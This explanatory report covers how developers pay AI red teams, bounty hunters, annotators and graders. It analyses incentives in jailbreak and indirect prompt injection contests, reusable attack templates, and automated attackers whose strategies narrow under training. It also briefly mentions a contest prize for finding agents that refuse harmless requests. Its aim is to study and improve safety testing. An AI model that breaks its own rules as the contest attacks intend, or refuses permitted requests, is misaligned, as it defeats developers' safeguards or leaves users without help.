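Oyama and colleagues derive a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saves on triage and rewards exceeds the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose a new rule saves $30,000 a year and valid severe reports fall from ten to eight. If a breach costs $10,000, the rule has helped, because at worst attackers exploit both unreported flaws and do $20,000 of damage. If a breach costs $100,000, the damage could reach $200,000,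 so the test is inconclusive.

A filter that removed only worthless reports would save triage time without driving anyone away. Zheng and colleagues tested AI models as filters. GPT-5, released in 2025, caught about 28% of the invalid reports when given only their text. When it was also given similar past reports and the reasons reviewers had rejected them, it caught 86% of the invalid reports in the one category they tested, but it also rejected 11% of the valid ones. With a $1,000 reward, an 11% risk of wrongful rejection costs a genuine finder $110 on average, which is less than the $200 of work that a report used to require. The developer could reduce that cost by having a person review rejected reports on appeal.

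## Recruiting and rewarding red teams

A developer that hires a red team chooses the testers instead of waiting to see who responds to a bounty. It tells them what to attack and pays them to search for a set period. It can divide the system among them to limit duplicate work, and if they find nothing, it at least knows who looked and where. But it may pay for weeks of work that expose no faults.

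Some developers use both. In November, OpenAI announced higher bounty rewards and a security sprint with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

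### What each form of pay rewards

Suppose a tester can spend a 40-hour week in one of two ways. Reworking a known fault reliably produces ten minor variations, worth $100 each to the developer. Searching an unexplored part of the system has a 10% chance of exposing a serious fault worth $200,000, and otherwise produces nothing. The search is worth $20,000 to the developer on average, compared with $1,000 for the variations. The table shows what the tester expects to earn.

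| Pay rule | Reworking a known fault | Searching for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $400 per finding | $4,000 | $40 |
| $12,000 to whichever of three testers has the most findings | $4,000 if the other two also rework | $0 if the other two rework |
| 20% of each finding's value, by severity | $200 | $4,000 |

Hourly pay gives the tester no financial reason to favor or avoid the search, so the developer can ask for it and has a fair chance of getting it. But a tester who makes little effort also earns $4,000, and one who makes the job last longer earns more.

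A fee per finding pays testers 100 times as much for the variations as for the search. It also gives them a reason to split one fault into two reports or submit it again in different words.

Ranking testers by the total value of their findings, instead of by how many they submit, would not fix the contest. If the other two testers search, both find nothing 81% of the time, and the tester with ten minor variations wins. Reworking then earns $9,720 on average, while searching would earn the third tester only $4,000, even if the testers split the prize when nobody finds anything. In this example, reworking pays better whatever the other two do, because a tester only has to beat the others.

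Paying by severity favours the search, but the tester earns nothing nine weeks in ten and $40,000 in the tenth. Severity also usually comes in classes, which makes borderline findings attractive. If a medium fault pays $500 and a high one $5,000, a day spent raising a borderline finding's chance of the high grade by 20 percentage points is worth $900, more than the $500 for another medium fault. The developer saves $4,500 by choosing the lower grade.

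A developer can combine two of these rules by paying $80 an hour plus 4% of each finding's value. The tester then earns $4,000 on average for the search or $3,240 for the variations, with $3,200 guaranteed in either case.

### Hiring on a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $100,000 for a red team and asks five equally useful specialists for their prices. If it pays each person what they ask, someone willing to work for $10,000 will ask for more. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) gives a rule that removes this incentive and never exceeds the budget.

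1. The developer lists the asking prices from lowest to highest: $10,000, $15,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $60,000.
2. It finds the largest number *k* for which the *k*th price is at most the budget divided by *k*. The third price, $20,000, is below $33,333, but the fourth, $30,000, is above $25,000. The developer therefore hires three people.
3. It pays each of them the lower of two amounts: an equal share of the budget, which is $33,333, and the next asking price, which is $30,000. Each gets $30,000, and the total is $90,000.

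The specialist whose true cost is $20,000 gains $10,000 from the job. Any asking price below $30,000 would bring the same pay, but at $31,000 this specialist would drop to fourth place and lose the job. Asking for less than the true cost doesn't help either. The specialist whose true cost is $30,000 could get hired by asking for $24,000, but the developer would then hire four people at $25,000 each, and this specialist would lose $5,000.

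Each person does best by asking for their true cost, whatever the others ask. The rule is also detail-free, meaning that the developer needs no estimate of anyone's costs. Step 3 needs its second amount because without it a specialist could gain by understating their cost. For example, if the third and fourth specialists had costs of $28,000 and $32,000, and the developer paid equal shares of $33,333, the fourth could ask for $27,000, take the third's place and receive $1,333 more than their cost.

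A developer that knew everyone's costs could have hired four people for $75,000. Singer proves that the rule always hires at least half as many people as a developer with full knowledge could, and that no rule without a random element can guarantee more. To see why, suppose two specialists each ask for $51,000, so the developer can hire only one. If that person's true cost were instead $5,000, a developer that knew this could hire both for $56,000. But to keep bids honest, the rule must still pay that person at least $51,000, since they could have asked for that much and still been hired. The remaining $49,000 is too little to hire the other.

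The rule does not stop specialists from colluding. The rejected $30,000 specialist loses nothing by asking for $33,000, which raises each hired specialist's pay by $3,000, and could take a share of that increase in return.

### When testers differ in skill

Suppose the $30,000 specialist would find 12 serious faults and each of the others would find two. The developer hires the three cheapest testers, who find six faults in total. This could easily happen, because skilled testers often have better-paid work elsewhere and so ask for more.

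Singer also has a version for unequal sellers, in which the buyer ranks them by value per dollar. In its basic form, the developer would hire the $30,000 specialist for about $85,700 and the $10,000 one for about $14,300, and get 14 faults. With some adjustments, the rule guarantees at least a fifth of the value the buyer could get if it knew every seller's costs. But the developer has to know how many faults each person will find. Later work, such as *Optimal Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Additive Valuations* (2019) and *From Welfare to Utility* (2026), also assumes that the buyer knows each seller's value. If the developer asked testers how many faults they would find, they would have every reason to exaggerate.

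Paying part of the reward by results can help, because testers who expect to find more faults will accept a lower fee. Suppose each serious fault is worth $25,000 and the developer also pays testers 5% of that value for each one they find. The skilled specialist expects to earn $15,000 from this share and can lower their asking price to $15,000. The others expect $2,500 each, so their prices fall to $7,500, $12,500, $17,500 and $57,500. If the developer keeps $40,000 for the shares and applies Singer's rule to the other $60,000, it hires the skilled specialist and the two cheapest testers for $17,500 each. They find 16 faults, and the total cost is $72,500. But overconfident testers will also lower their prices, so the developer still needs some evidence of skill.

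Testers' findings may also overlap. Two people who would find the same 12 faults are worth little more than one. Singer's rule for such cases guarantees only about 1/118 of the best possible value on average, although a tighter proof might raise this figure.

No guarantee is possible when the team is useless without every member. Suppose a test needs both a biologist and a security specialist, whose costs are $10,000 each. Either could ask for $90,000 and the developer would still have to hire them, so getting both to bid honestly would require paying each at least $90,000. The developer should instead negotiate with one firm that supplies the whole team.

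### What a public contest pays for

A contest can show who is skilled before a developer hires anyone. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran one in which people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. It covered 44 forbidden behaviours and 22 models. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it. AI judges gave instant verdicts and government experts heard appeals, so the developers did not judge attacks on their own models.

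Gray Swan's *agent red teaming* divides the $171,800 prize pool as follows:

- $86,000 went to the people with the most breaks, in weekly and overall rankings.
- $45,000 was for sharing out equally among breaks.
- $25,800 was for $300 bonuses to the first person to break a model on every behaviour in a weekly set.
- $10,000 was for people who found agents refusing harmless requests.
- $5,000 was for newcomers who achieved their first break.

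Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks and 161 prize winners, so roughly 92% of participants won no money. The top ten, about 0.5% of participants, won $53,700, or 31% of the prize pool.

This was a fairly flat prize structure. The prize for first place overall was only $2,000, and the person in fourth place earned the most in total, $9,262. In a smaller contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the winner took $8,000 of the $14,600 in ranking prizes. That contest also offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which a rival could take over with a shorter one. This gave people a reason to keep improving a successful attack, but not necessarily to find a different fault.

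The 62,000 breaks covered at most 968 combinations of model and behaviour, so each combination was broken about 64 times on average. A participant earned nothing extra for breaking the same combination twice, but many participants could earn money for the same one. The top five participants tied at 924 breaks, which equals 44 behaviours on 21 models, so they had probably broken everything that counted. Speed decided their order. Repeated breaks help measure how easily a model fails, but a developer looking for new faults would get less for its money.

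Sharing a fixed sum among all breaks capped the total cost. At $5 each, 62,000 breaks would have cost $310,000. The uncertainty fell on the participants, who couldn't know what a break would be worth until the end.

A follow-up contest had a $40,000 prize pool and 464 participants. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted 8,648 successful attacks after removing exact duplicates, and sorted the submissions into 27 broad strategies. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers found five such templates, and for four of them every example came from a single participant. Participants who have a working template can easily add to their score by reusing it.

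The contest results also suggest that paying the same amount for every break is a mistake. The most resistant model failed in 0.5% of attempts and the weakest in 8.5%, so a break took about 200 attempts on the most resistant model and 12 on the weakest. Attacks that beat the most resistant model also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that beat one of the weaker models worked on the most resistant one. A developer could therefore pay more for breaks of resistant models, as long as it sets the rates from earlier results and does not let participants influence them.

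CAISI, the US government body that worked on the study, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such contests show how models perform against attackers who keep adapting. These contests now run regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, and a larger one with $300,000 in prizes followed in October. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive says fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because testing agents takes more technical skill than testing chatbots. The company offers beginners' challenges and invites top performers to join paid testing projects.

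A contest selects people who are good at the tasks it sets, so it may miss testers who would notice other problems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise that recruited broadly and enrolled 457 people, and a Singapore exercise that looked for bias across nine countries and their languages.

### Why automated attackers repeat themselves

Developers also train AI models to do red teaming. The simplest reward is 1 for an attack that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Suppose one strategy works 40% of the time and another works 30% of the time. A model that uses both equally averages 0.35 per attack, while a model that uses only the first averages 0.40. Training therefore pushes the model towards using only the first strategy, even if the second exposes a different fault.

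In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker with this reward in three runs while also training the model it attacked. Tava measured variety by how far apart the attacks for each goal were in a numerical representation of their text. After 24 updates, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, while their first-attempt success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, so an early check could have missed the later loss.

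The target's defences do not seem to cause the narrowing. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), found that the attacker kept 50% of its variety after 12 updates against a fixed target and 89% against one that was also learning. Attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled failures, which gave the attacker an incentive to stay close to what had worked. Tava ran each version only once and did not test a different reward, so the evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is indirect.

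A developer can add a reward for variety, but its size and conditions matter. Suppose each successful attack in the earlier example earns a bonus equal to *d* times the share of other attacks that use a different strategy. The two strategies earn the same when the share *x* of attacks using the stronger one satisfies

0.4(1 + *d*(1 − *x*)) = 0.3(1 + *dx*).

If *d* is 1, *x* is about 71%, so the attacker uses both strategies. If *d* is one third or less, the bonus is too small to have any effect, so the attacker uses only the stronger strategy. If failed attacks could also earn the bonus, a useless strategy would become worth trying. If *d* were 1 and one useless strategy were available, the attacker would use it a tenth of the time.

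In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded variety only when an attack was already effective. Their attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest alternatives.

The developer also has to decide what counts as a different attack. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can earn some variety rewards by rewording a few strategies, much as a tester paid per finding can resubmit the same fault in new words. Its remedy is to keep a running record of the strategies already tried and reward attacks that the record does not cover.

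A developer can also get some variety by assigning an attacker different goals. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker rewarded for any harmful output may learn to elicit only profanity. They instead gave their attacker a specific goal each time, drawn from a varied set, and rewarded it for achieving that goal. After training, the attacker also did better than the untrained model on goals it had never seen.

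## Paying annotators whose effort can be spot-checked

A developer can confirm a red-teamer's finding by running the attack again, but most annotation, such as marking the better of two answers, has no such test. An annotator who picks answers at random submits work that looks just like careful work. To discourage this, a data company can mix in check questions, which have known answers, and pay a bonus to annotators who get enough of them right.

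### Why carelessness matters and is hard to see

Developers commonly use these labels to train a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so errors in the labels can affect everything the main model writes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets, and cites experiments in which models trained on noisier labels performed worse. A company can't trace a poor model's faults to a careless annotator, because the model was trained on a mixture of labels from many people and AI systems.

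Disagreement between annotators is also a poor guide to effort. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other. Two careful annotators then agree 52% of the time, while a guesser agrees with anyone 50% of the time. Guessers stand out only on clearer questions, such as one where careful annotators split 95 to 5 and therefore agree with one another 90.5% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to check to tell a fully careful annotator from one who sometimes guesses. For three of their four real datasets, the number was at least 100 to 500, because preferences on most questions were close to evenly split. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could hire them to do the annotation instead.

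### A bonus for eight right out of ten

Suppose a batch of 200 comparisons includes ten check questions, and an annotator who gets at least eight of them right earns a bonus *b*. Careful annotators answer each check question correctly 95% of the time, so they pass 98.8% of the time. Guessers are right half the time and pass 5.5% of the time. If careful work on the batch costs the annotator *c* in time and attention, it beats guessing when

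0.988*b* − *c* ≥ 0.055*b*, which gives *b* ≥ 1.07*c*.

A company that knows an annotator's cost is $10 can get careful work by offering $10.71. If it knows only that costs go up to $20, it has to offer everyone $21.42 to be sure of careful work. The annotator whose cost is $10 then collects $21.17 on average instead of $10.59. If costs are spread evenly between zero and $20, not knowing each annotator's cost doubles the total bill.

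The company may prefer to let some annotators guess. If a careful batch is worth $30 to it and a guessed batch is worth nothing, the best bonus is about $15.44. With that bonus, 72% of annotators work carefully and the company gains $10.39 per annotator, compared with $8.83 if it pays enough to make everyone work carefully. It can also discard most of the guessed batches, since 94.5% of guessers fail the check. Paying enough to make everyone work carefully becomes the best policy when a careful batch is worth more than about $41.

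### Annotators who are only slightly careless

The calculation assumes that annotators either read every question carefully or guess on all of them. An annotator could instead read 85% of the questions carefully and guess the rest. If full care costs $20 and the bonus is $21.42, this annotator still passes about 90% of the time and nets $2.20 on average, compared with $1.17 for full care. With a pass mark of eight, the company would have to raise the bonus to about $71 to make full care the best choice. Raising the pass mark to nine would be much better, because a bonus of $22.15 would then be enough.

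*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of response in general, using "golden question" to mean a check question. In its principal-agent model, the annotator can choose any level of effort, and the company sees only the answers to *n* check questions. The company estimates effort as the level that makes those answers most likely, then pays a base salary, plus a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The annotator is risk-averse, so pay that depends partly on luck has to be higher on average. The researchers compare the company's gain with what it would gain if it could see effort directly.

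Adding check questions makes the test more accurate, which makes it safer for annotators to do slightly less work, so they cut their effort towards the pass mark. The company has to adjust the standard and the bonus to keep effort at the level it wants, and some good annotators continue to fail. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the company's loss therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of check questions. Going from 100 check questions to 1,000 cuts the loss to about a quarter. If annotators kept their effort fixed somewhat above the standard, the chance of failing a good one by bad luck would shrink exponentially as the company added questions.

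Paying a fixed amount for each correct answer makes the loss shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, so a tenfold increase in *n* cuts the loss to a tenth. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. Per-answer pay can still cost more than a bonus. In the example with ten questions, an annotator who doesn't mind risk would need $4.44 per correct check answer to read everything. That comes to about $42 in total, roughly twice the cost of the bonus with a pass mark of nine.

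Both papers assume that the company knows the annotator's effort costs and attitude to risk well enough to predict how much effort a given contract will produce, so neither contract is detail-free.

### What makes a good check question

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude from their model that a check question should have a highly certain answer and look like the rest of the work.

The table shows why certainty matters. It gives the smallest bonus that makes full care better than pure guessing for an annotator whose cost is $20, with ten check questions and a pass mark of eight.

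| Careful annotators agree with the answer key | They pass | Smallest bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 98.8% | $21.42 |
| 90% of the time | 93.0% | $22.85 |
| 80% of the time | 67.8% | $32.10 |
| 70% of the time | 38.3% | $60.96 |

To find suitable questions, the researchers select the comparisons where an existing reward model has the highest confidence, and suggest that human experts then filter the list. They tested the model on the 10% of questions with the highest confidence in each of six datasets. In most of the datasets, its choice matched the recorded human choice on more than 90% of these questions.

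They tested whether the appearance of check questions matters with 90 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer of two answers to nine prompts. Two were check questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The check questions looked like the others for 45 people, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

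| Type of check question | Accuracy on the other seven questions, people who passed | Accuracy, people who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good annotators from poor ones by 11 percentage points, compared with seven for the instructed ones. That difference is modest for groups of 45 people who each answered only seven scored questions. Both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment tests how well the questions sort annotators, not whether a bonus makes people more careful. Someone who guessed would pass a two-question check one time in four. For real use, the researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred check questions.

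### Asking the same question twice

A company can do without an answer key by repeating some questions and comparing each annotator's two answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues call this self-consistency monitoring. In their model, an annotator is careful on a fraction η of questions and flips a coin on the rest. The chance that two answers match is

½ + ½(1 − δ)η,

where δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful annotator matches 95% of the time and a guesser matches 50% of the time. Ten repeated questions with a pass mark of eight then need the same $21.42 bonus as ten check questions.

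The formula does not depend on how opinion is split in the population, so the method works just as well on questions that divide people. If a careful annotator agreed with an expert only 65% of the time, the chance of agreement would rise by 15 percentage points between guessing and full care, instead of 45. By the paper's error bounds, the expert would then have to check about nine times as many labels for the same accuracy.

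The researchers calculated the benefits using four existing datasets and assumed values for effort and data quality. Self-consistency checks generally left the company closer to the ideal than expert checks did. The advantage was largest in a dataset where most preferences were nearly even, and smaller where preferences were clear. They did not test the method with paid annotators.

A real annotator might also be harder to catch than the model's coin-flipping one. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent but does almost no reading. Check questions can catch this habit if the right answer is sometimes the shorter one, so it makes sense for a company to use them alongside consistency checks.

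### How spot checks fail

An annotator who can recognise the check questions needs to read only those to earn the bonus. If reading the whole batch of 200 costs $20, reading the ten check questions costs $1. The annotator who reads only those ten passes 98.8% of the time and nets $20.17 on average from the $21.42 bonus, while someone who reads the whole batch nets $1.17. A larger bonus raises both amounts equally, so the incentive to cheat stays the same.

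The two criteria for check questions also conflict when most of the work consists of close calls, because questions with obvious answers then look different from the rest. An annotator can glance at each pair, answer the obvious ones and guess the others. Repeated questions would expose this if they included some of the close calls.

AI tools create a similar problem. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers in language or related subjects, and 44% had seen signs that people used AI models to write answers they were paid to write themselves. Respondents mostly detected this from the style of the text and from unusually fast completion. An annotator who uses AI to choose preference labels could avoid both signs, because a label has no writing style and the annotator can wait before submitting it.

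If a free AI tool gets 80% of the check questions right, an annotator for whom careful reading costs $20 needs a bonus of at least $64 to prefer it to using the tool. If the tool gets 95% right, no bonus is large enough. Choosing check questions with a reward model makes high tool accuracy more likely, because it selects the questions on which an AI system already predicts people's choices well. An AI tool may also give the same answer every time, in which case repeated questions would not reveal its use.

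Check questions can also penalize people for their opinions. Suppose a company hires annotators from another country who agree with its answer key only 70% of the time, even when they read carefully. With a $21.42 bonus, careful work is better than guessing only for annotators whose cost of working carefully is below about $7. The others may guess, leave, or learn to give the answers the company expects. The company may conclude that the whole group is careless and lose the views it hired them to provide. Repeating questions avoids this by comparing each annotator's answers with their own earlier ones. Scoring annotators against their peers also needs no answer key, although it can still penalize those in the minority.

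### Paying an expert who may learn in unknown ways

Some evaluators investigate a question whose answer becomes known later, such as whether a new model has a serious fault. The developer may know one way to find the answer but not every method the evaluator could use. Carroll (2019) applies his worst-case approach to this problem in *Robust incentives for information acquisition*. A principal who must make a decision hires an expert, who can learn about the true state of the world at a cost. The state is revealed afterwards, and pay can depend on it and on the expert's report. As in his 2015 model, both parties are risk-neutral and limited liability holds.

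Suppose a new model is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the developer's payoffs are as follows.

| Decision | Model is sound | Model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Delay | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cancel | $0 | $65,000 |

Without advice, the developer's expected payoff is $60,000. The expert can run a $1,000 test that reveals the truth, which would raise the expected payoff to $82,500 before costs.

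The developer could let the expert recommend a decision and pay a fixed share of the resulting payoff. But an expert who learned nothing would still receive a share of $60,000. As Carroll explains in *Robust Incentives for Effort* (2013), the developer can subtract an amount that depends on the state. This leaves the reward for learning unchanged because the expert cannot affect the state. Limited liability restricts how much the developer can subtract. Cancelling a sound model yields a payoff of zero, so any deduction for sound models would make the pay for that recommendation negative.

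Carroll's solution is to leave some decisions out of the payment formula. The expert names the best decision overall, which the developer follows, and also the best decision from a restricted list, which determines the pay. If the list contains only release and delay, the developer can deduct $60,000 for a sound model and $20,000 for a faulty one. The expert then receives a share of $40,000 for naming the better of the two, and nothing for naming the worse. *Contracts for acquiring information* (2021) gives the general formula for this payment:

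α*y*(*d*, ω) − β(ω),

where α is the share, *y*(*d*, ω) is the payoff from the listed decision *d* in state ω, and β(ω) is the lowest value of α*y* for any listed decision in that state.

| Payment rule | Best share | Average pay for the known test | Developer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole payoff | 11.0% | $9,100 | $65,300 |
| Share after deductions, all three decisions listed | 11.7% | $8,500 | $66,500 |
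| Share after deductions, cancel left out | 15.8% | $6,300 | $68,400 |

The guarantee works as it did for the reviewer paid a fixed share. Under the last rule, the known test leaves the expert about $5,300 after costs, so the payoff from any other method must exceed the deductions by about $33,700 on average. The deductions average $40,000, so the developer keeps at least $68,400 after paying the expert.

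Carroll proves that a contract of this form, which he calls a restricted-investment contract, has the best guarantee under quite general conditions. In his survey, he adds that the best contract is an exact share of the payoff only in special cases. Because the expert's pay depends on the true state, the developer has to learn that state even if it delays or cancels the release. The contract therefore can't be used for most preference labels, for which no true answer is ever revealed.

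An all-or-nothing bonus can be the better choice when the developer knows more about how the expert learns. Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, considers an expert who estimates a number for a principal with a fixed budget and no other use for the money. The expert can make the estimate more precise by putting in more effort. If the errors follow a normal distribution or one of several other common patterns, the best rule pays the whole budget when the estimate is close enough to the truth and nothing otherwise. This holds however much effort precision takes. But Wu's expert can change only the precision of the estimate, so the result does not cover a reviewer who may use methods the developer did not foresee.

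A developer that can choose among several experts doesn't need to estimate their costs. Braverman and Oshri (2018), in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures*, design an auction in which each expert bids the net benefit they can promise the developer. The highest bidder wins but has to deliver only the second-highest bid. If three experts could provide information worth $30,000, $22,000 and $15,000 after costs, the developer hires the best one and gains $22,000 on average, and the expert keeps $8,000. Each expert does best by bidding honestly, whatever the others do. However, payments can be negative, and the developer gets information from only one expert.

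## Paying graders when there is no answer key

Check questions work only if someone knows the answers. A developer may have no answer it trusts for a long medical explanation or a large piece of code, but it can still give the same output to two graders and compare their reports.

### Why pay for agreement rewards empty answers

The simplest rule pays both graders when they agree. Suppose half of a model's answers are sound and half are faulty. Careful graders pass a sound answer 85% of the time and a faulty one 45% of the time, because many faults are hard to spot. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses these figures in an example about product reviews.

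A grader who finds a fault should still expect the other grader to pass the answer, with a probability of 54%. If agreement pays $1, reporting the fault earns 46 cents on average and keeping quiet earns 54 cents. Two graders who pass everything without reading earn even more, because they always agree and collect the full dollar, while honest graders agree 62.5% of the time. If one grader passes everything, the other gains nothing by reading, so this is an equilibrium. A larger payment for agreement only makes passing everything more attractive.

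### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Peer prediction pays participants without an answer key, basing the payment for each report on how it relates to other participants' reports. In Miller and colleagues' method, the first grader reports only "pass" or "fail". The developer turns that report into a forecast of the second grader's report and pays the first grader for the forecast's accuracy. The forecast gives a 71% chance that the second grader says "pass" if the first said "pass", and a 54% chance if the first said "fail".

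The payment follows a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when the forecast matches the true probabilities. One such rule is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Adding $2 keeps every payment positive in this example.

| First grader's report | Second grader says "pass" | Second grader says "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | $1.66 | $0.76 |
| Fail | $1.38 | $1.23 |

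Now a grader who finds a fault expects to earn $1.31 for reporting it and $1.24 for hiding it. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, even when a grader expects to be in the minority.

The incentive to read is weak, though. If the second grader is honest, careful reading earns only 2.4 cents more on average than passing everything unread. The developer can fix this by increasing the differences between the payments, more than tenfold if reading costs 25 cents.

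The developer also has to know what share of answers is sound and how often careful graders pass sound and unsound answers, and the graders have to hold the same beliefs. The method doesn't remove the empty equilibrium either. Two graders who pass everything earn $1.66 each, compared with an average of $1.37 for honest work. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof that some empty equilibrium will always pay more than honesty when there are two graders, a single yes-or-no question and an incentive-compatible payment that depends only on their answers.

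### A scheme that breaks when the system improves

Bergemann and colleagues give an example with two types of agent that shows how much depends on the developer's numbers. It can be applied to two AI graders inspecting a log. A grader is type H if it sees nothing wrong and type L if it sees a fault. Half of all logs are clean, and both graders are then type H. In the other half, exactly one grader sees a fault. The developer wants both graders to approve clean logs and reject faulty ones, but each grader prefers to approve.

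The developer asks each grader for its type, tells both what to do and prohibits anything else. It also cancels the preference for approving by deducting an equal amount from the reward of a grader that approves. That leaves a score for the report itself:

2β(*t*) − (the sum of the squares of β).

Here β is what a grader of the reported type believes about the other grader's type, and β(*t*) is the probability that such a grader assigns to the type *t* that the other grader reports. A type-H grader thinks the other is type H with probability 2/3, and a type-L grader is certain that the other is type H.

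| Report | Other grader reports H | Other grader reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| L | 1 | −1 |

A grader does best by being honest, whether or not it saw a fault. If it saw nothing wrong, it scores (2/3)(7/9) + (1/3)(1/9) = 5/9 on average for saying so, and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for inventing a fault. If it saw a fault, it scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it.

Now suppose the AI system improves and the developer keeps the same payments. If a type-H grader thinks the other is H with probability *p*, honesty scores 1/9 + 2*p*/3 and inventing a fault scores 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.9, honesty scores 0.71 and the invented fault scores 0.80. The breaking point is where the two are equal:

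1/9 + 2*p*/3 = 2*p* − 1, which gives *p* = 5/6.

The probability *p* exceeds 5/6 once more than 5/7 of the logs (about 71%) are clean. The developer would then start to receive false alarms because its system had become safer.

Larger rewards would not help, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the breaking point at 5/6. Bergemann and colleagues prove that large enough rewards can secure any plan the agents can carry out, but the proof requires the developer to know what each type believes, and different types to hold different beliefs. Recalculating the scores for *p* = 0.9 restores honesty, but the advantage of honesty for either type falls from 2/9 to 1/50 because the two types now hold almost the same beliefs.

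### How far a design can stretch

A developer can get some protection by paying more than its estimates require. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two people who label photographs as cats or tigers. The animals are equally common, each labeller is right 90% of the time, and looking at a photograph costs 0.1.

Honest labellers agree 82% of the time, and looking costs each of them 0.1. If agreement pays 1 and disagreement costs 1, an honest labeller nets 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.54 on average, and one who answers without looking nets zero. The smallest payment that covers the cost of looking is 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement, which pays an honest labeller exactly 0.1 on average.

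If the labellers are really right only 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of photographs. The larger payment still leaves them 0.26 after costs. The smaller one averages 0.056, so looking is no longer worthwhile. In general, a payment of ±*K* covers the cost of looking at accuracy *a* if

*K*(2*a* − 1)² ≥ 0.1.

The larger payment therefore works as long as accuracy is at least about 66%, while the smaller one fails if accuracy is below 90%. If the 90% estimate was right, the larger payment costs the developer 0.54 more per label than necessary.

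This protection holds when labellers are less accurate, but it can fail when most of the photographs show the same animal. If a share *q* of the photographs are cats, someone who always answers "cat" earns 1.6*q* − 0.8 without looking. This exceeds the 0.54 that honest work pays once *q* is above about 84%.

Han and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers changes of every kind up to a certain size. The developer designs the payments for one probability distribution and builds in a margin δ:

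- An honest labeller must earn at least δ more than the cost of looking.
- One who looks and then lies must earn at least δ less than that cost.
- One who doesn't look must lose at least δ on average.

If κ is the largest payment or charge, honesty remains the best choice for every distribution within δ/(2κ) of the one assumed in the design. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The limit applies to a labeller's beliefs about the other labeller, both before looking and after each possible observation.

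Applying the formula to the cats and tigers gives these payments.

| Largest change covered | Agreement | Disagreement | Average cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.21 | −0.27 | 0.13 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.54 | −0.89 | 0.28 |

In this example, the first five points of protection cost little, the next five cost much more, and no payment can extend the guarantee beyond about 12 points. The limit is at most one half for any task, and Han and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no mechanism can ensure honesty for every distribution. A developer with a poor initial estimate may therefore need some true labels before it can rely on comparisons between graders.

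All of these rules charge graders for disagreement, which is not allowed under limited liability. Paying graders an additional fixed fee of 5/32 would remove the charge from the cheapest rule but raise its average cost per label from 0.10 to about 0.26.

### Comparing answers across many tasks

A developer with many outputs to grade can use graders' reports to learn how often they agree by chance. A 2013 method for yes-or-no questions pays 1 if two graders agree on a task they share and deducts 1 if the first grader's answer to a second task matches the other grader's answer to a third. The graders don't know which tasks are used for which comparison.

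In the example with sound and faulty answers, honest graders agree on 62.5% of shared tasks and 54.5% of mismatched ones, so they earn an average of 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 per shared task. Two graders who pass everything agree on all tasks of both kinds, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

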